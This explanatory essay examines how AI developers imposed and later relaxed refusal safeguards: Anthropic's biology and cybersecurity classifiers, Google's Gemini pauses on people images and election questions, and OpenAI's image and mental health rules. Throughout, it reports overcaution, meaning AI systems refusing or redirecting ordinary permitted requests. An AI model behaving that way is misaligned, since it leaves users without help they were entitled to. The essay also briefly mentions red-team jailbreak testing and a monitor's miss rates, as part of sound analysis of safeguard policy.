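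The safeguards probably lowered performance more on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards had switched to Opus 4.8. Some of that difference may be because the diverted tasks were harder.

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes an almost immediate backlash from AI researchers when they learned that the system would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). He is only one founder, and his business benefits when customers use several models, but Anthropic would notice the cost of losing customers.

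### The August update

Anthropic released the retrained classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, on 7 August. It expected users to see far fewer fallbacks when asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework, and said health professionals would get more help with clinical tasks.

A footnote to the announcement gave the expected fall in fallbacks of every kind on each product. These figures make it possible to estimate how many of the fallbacks biology had been causing. If biology accounts for a share *x* of all fallbacks, and the update removes 85% of those while leaving the rest unchanged, then:

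Fall in all fallbacks = 0.85 × *x*

Dividing each published figure by 0.85 gives *x*:

| Product | Expected fall in all fallbacks | Implied share caused by biology |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, the chat service | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork, an assistant for office work | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code, the programming tool | 17% | 20% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% |

The last column assumes that the 85% held on each product, but Anthropic gave it only for all of them together. Biology must still have caused at least 67% of the fallbacks on Claude.ai, even if the update removed every biology fallback there. The biology block was therefore the main reason ordinary chat users lost access to the stronger model, while programmers mostly lost it for other reasons. A company running a health app on the developer platform could have been an exception.

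### Whether the figures drove the decision

Anthropic had intended to narrow the block since launch, before the complaints began. It obtained the 85% figure by testing the new classifier, so that figure can't have prompted the work either. The figure may have helped Anthropic decide that the classifier was ready, but the company had set no public threshold for that decision.

Other figures may have mattered more inside the company. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. Its staff could presumably see which harmless requests triggered the classifier most often and write rules to allow them. If they did, they used measurement to decide how to narrow the block. The available evidence suggests that a technical fix made the August update possible, and that complaints and competition made it more urgent. Anthropic has published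 nothing showing that it estimated users' losses and compared them with the expected harm.

The announcement also gave no false-negative rate. Anthropic wrote that it had verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but "generally" could mean 99% of the time or 80%.

The 85% fall in fallbacks is almost useless for checking whether the new classifier still blocks harmful requests, because those requests are so rare. Suppose the old classifier blocked 100,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the new one releases 85,000 of the legitimate ones. Fallbacks fall by 85% if the new classifier still blocks all 10 harmful requests and by 85.01% if it misses them all, and both figures round to 85%.

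Anthropic has published both error rates for another safeguard. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of harm right after it replies. On Fable 5, this system caught 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Readers can use these figures to judge whether missing about a fifth of the flagged conversations is acceptable.

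This system only flags conversations for later review, so an attacker gains little from knowing its miss rate. The miss rate of a classifier that blocks requests is more sensitive, since an attacker could use it to estimate how many attempts to make. But Anthropic could have given the figure to outside testers and published their opinion of it. It did release some evidence of this kind for cybersecurity at launch. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, some disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. The August announcement contained no comparable result for biology.

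### Later changes to Fable

Anthropic loosened the safeguards twice more in 2026, with Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 in November.

| Date | Subject | Reported reduction | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Biology | About 85% | Biology-related fallbacks in its own tests |
| September | Cybersecurity | About 60% | Interventions per Claude Code session |
| November | Cybersecurity | About 60% | Blocks in early testing on three products |
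| November | Biology | About 40% | Blocks in early testing on three products |

In its September announcement, Anthropic uses the 60% figure for two different measures. It first says that the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", and later that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, which would include correct ones. Both can be true only if false positives and correct interventions fell by about the same proportion, or if nearly all the interventions had been false positives.

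Some of the reduction also came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The 60% reduction in blocks combines the effects of this policy change and better accuracy, so it doesn't show how much the classifier improved. Anthropic did test the new cybersecurity safeguards for robustness, with help from outside organisations, and reported no evidence of a jailbreak in its most serious category.

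In the November figures reported by Help Net Security, cybersecurity blocks fell by 60%, biology blocks by 40% and all blocks by 55%. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks had been about cybersecurity (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55). This estimate is rough because the published figures are rounded, but it is consistent with the August update having removed most of the biology blocks that ordinary users met.

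If the reductions compound, biology blocks on comparable requests would have fallen to about 9% of their June level by November (0.15 × 0.6) and cybersecurity blocks to about 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Both estimates multiply figures that Anthropic measured in different ways, so they could be far from the true values. The company said that the November safeguards were as robust as the previous ones, but again gave no miss rate for biology.

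### The research that stayed blocked

The August update still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and in November Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research. The danger is greatest in these fields, but refusals there probably also hurt legitimate users most. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A scientist attempting something similar with Fable 5 would be asking about toxicology and molecular design.

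Anthropic has published figures that suggest how much such a scientist might lose. Its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Later, Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 targets, and nearly 50% of them did, compared with 10–15% typically in the field. A laboratory that paid to test 100 designs might therefore get almost 50 usable ones instead of 10 to 15.

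Those figures overstate the harm done by the block, because they don't compare Mythos with Opus 5, which was still available to researchers who were refused. Faster design also doesn't mean medicines reach patients ten times sooner. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that many of the delays in drug development come from policy and operations. Anthropic presented all these results as evidence of what its models can do, and didn't use them to estimate the harm done by its restriction.

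Anthropic also has a stake in this decision. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report, describes the company's new laboratory and its plans to run its own drug programmes. Anthropic's scientists could use the unrestricted model for months while most outside scientists could not. There is no evidence that this influenced the block, and the company's efforts to give outside researchers access suggest that it didn't. Still, it is a good reason to have someone outside Anthropic review how long the restriction should last.

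Also in September, Anthropic caught what may have been bioweapons research, which CBS News covered in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Business Standard notes that some people were sceptical of the company's claim. Two months later, Anthropic reduced biology blocks again, while continuing to refuse the public most help with research. This frightening case may have strengthened the argument for refusing research, but it evidently didn't prevent Anthropic from allowing more of the lower-risk questions.

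### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic chose to give verified researchers access rather than loosen the rule for the public. At launch, it planned to enrol a small number of biologists "in the coming weeks" and give them Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards. By 1 September, twelve weeks later, it had enrolled the first participants in the programme, now called the Life Sciences Verification Program, in partnership with the US government. Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at that point, so a vaccine laboratory in Brazil or Kenya had to keep using a weaker model. Anthropic said it was working to admit more domestic and international partners, and by November life science organisations could apply.

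The launch plan had suggested that participants would get a model without biology safeguards. The programme instead gives them Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for professional research. This could let Anthropic admit more people, because each poses a smaller risk, but the safeguards may still block some of their work.

The programme also makes it easier to justify keeping the public block, because Anthropic can direct refused researchers to another route. The strength of that justification depends on how many applicants Anthropic accepts, how long they wait and whom it rejects, but the programme's announcements include none of this information. Anthropic could publish it without revealing anything about its classifiers to attackers.

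OpenAI has also kept its standard biology safeguards, though it admits they cause friction for legitimate researchers. The company says it puts safety first when a request is dual-use, but it doesn't say how many researchers the safeguards affect or what result would lead it to change them. Without figures for the safeguards' benefits and drawbacks, outsiders can't tell whether keeping them is the right decision.

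### Google's pause on images of people

On 22 February 2024, Google imposed a much simpler blanket refusal when it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating any images of people. Gemini had been able to draw people for about three weeks when users began sharing historically absurd results, including Second World War German soldiers who were Black or Asian.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure the next day in a post titled *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.* Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for prompts where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts entirely. While Google worked to correct these faults, including the over-refusal, it refused every request for a picture of a person.

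A few days later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped the feature would return within weeks, but Google didn't begin restoring it until 28 August, six months later. It was restored first for paying subscribers in English, using a new image model called Imagen 3. The new version still wouldn't make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people or depict children. Google attributed the return to technical improvements, better test sets and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

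Google imposed this restriction because of public ridicule and lifted it after a technical fix. Hassabis expected the feature back within weeks, but it stayed off for half a year, with no published deadline to hold Google to. Rival image generators could draw people throughout, but that competition wasn't enough to keep Google on schedule. Google doesn't appear to have published how many requests it refused in those six months, or what test result the new model had to achieve. The refused requests would have included a teacher's illustration for a worksheet and a small shop's advertisement. Most of those users could have found another image generator, so the total loss was probably modest.

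### Gemini's refusals about elections

Google kept another of its restrictions for longer. In December 2023, it announced that it would limit the election questions its chatbot answered in 2024, out of caution about an important subject. By March 2024, it was applying the limits in India, which was about to vote, and in other countries with elections. The chatbot, Gemini, responded to even basic questions about candidates by suggesting a Google search.

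A few weeks before the Indian rollout, a government minister complained publicly about Gemini's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The complaint may have made Google more careful, but it can't explain the original policy, which Google had announced two months earlier.

In March 2025, four months after the US election, TechCrunch reported that Gemini still declined many political questions, although other developers had begun to let their chatbots discuss politics more freely. When TechCrunch asked Gemini to name the US president and vice president, it sometimes refused or made mistakes. Google said it was fixing those errors. With the election over, the original reason for caution had mostly disappeared in the US.

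Google doesn't seem to have announced when the restriction ended, so the date is unclear. The Oversight Board tested newer Gemini models in March 2026, but its tests didn't cover facts about elections, so they don't establish the date either.

A link to Google Search was a reasonable substitute for an answer, especially to a question such as where to vote, so users lost little from each refusal. That probably made the policy easy to leave in place. A wrong answer about polling hours could have made the news and kept someone from voting. As far as the public record shows, no published count of refused questions influenced the policy at any stage. It was adopted for fear of a visible mistake and was still in place in March 2025, even after competitors had loosened their own rules.

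### OpenAI's looser rules for images

OpenAI used the hidden cost of refusals to argue for loosening a restriction. In March 2025, it added a new image generator to ChatGPT and began allowing more requests, including some for pictures of public figures. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained in the essay *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals on sensitive subjects to rules aimed at preventing real-world harm.

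Jang argued that broad restrictions always feel safest because it is easy to dwell on what could go wrong. Requiring small everyday benefits, such as a better joke, to outweigh a hypothetical worst case undervalues them. She added that people rarely consider the harm of not acting, and mentioned "invisible graveyards", a phrase critics of drug regulators use for patients who died waiting for a treatment. Some benefits are also impossible to foresee, because nobody knows what people will do with a new tool until they have it.

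She gave examples of refusals that had harmed people in less obvious ways. Earlier systems had declined requests to make someone in a picture look heavier or more Asian, which implied that being either was offensive. For public figures, OpenAI let people opt out of appearing in images rather than judging who was famous enough to need protection. It kept stricter rules for children.

The argument is persuasive for images, because someone will notice if a new rule lets through cruel pictures of a particular person, and the company can then tighten the rule. The argument would be much weaker for a request that could help start an epidemic. The essay also doesn't estimate how much harm fake pictures of politicians do or how much good the jokes do, so it doesn't show that the good outweighs the harm.

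OpenAI's safety report on the image generator included tests for both unsafe images and unnecessary refusals. Jang didn't cite those scores in her argument, so they seem to have been a check on the new system rather than the reason for building it. The decision rested mainly on a principle about what users should be free to make. Competition probably contributed, because xAI's Grok already produced pictures of public figures with few restrictions.

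A later episode shows how a developer can respond to a vivid case of misuse without returning to a blanket rule. In October 2025, people used OpenAI's video generator, Sora, to make disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. After his estate objected, OpenAI paused videos of King and said that representatives of other historical figures could ask for the same, but it didn't block videos of all famous people.

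### ChatGPT and mental health

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that the company would relax restrictions it had introduced to protect people with mental health problems. He acknowledged that the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. OpenAI had been under pressure since August, when the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT.

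Altman said OpenAI could make the change because it had mitigated the serious mental health issues and had new tools. He promised a version with more personality within weeks and erotica for verified adults in December. He gave no figure for how many people the restrictions had affected, no measure of how much worse the product had become for them, and no test results to support the claim about mitigation.

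On 27 October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Altman had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, so the first percentage represents about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also reported that, across several types of mental health conversation, an updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards.

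The first two figures are base rates, which a decision like this needs. People who want fewer restrictions can cite the more than 99% of users who showed no such signs in a given week, and people who want more can cite the 1.2 million. The reduction in poor answers is evidence for the technical fix, although OpenAI measured it in its own tests and reported it 13 days after the announcement. None of the figures covers adults whom ChatGPT had refused or redirected without good reason, so the problem Altman had described remained unmeasured. Complaints from users who missed the warmer tone of an older model, GPT-4o, probably had more influence, since he promised to bring back what people had liked about it.

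Altman's post drew an angry reaction, mostly to its mention of erotica. The next day he wrote that OpenAI was not loosening its mental health policies and would treat users in crisis differently from everyone else. This is hard to reconcile with his first post unless he meant that only people who weren't in crisis would see fewer restrictions. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, with a warmer tone and more choice of personality, in November, but delayed the adult version from December to the first quarter of 2026. In March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.
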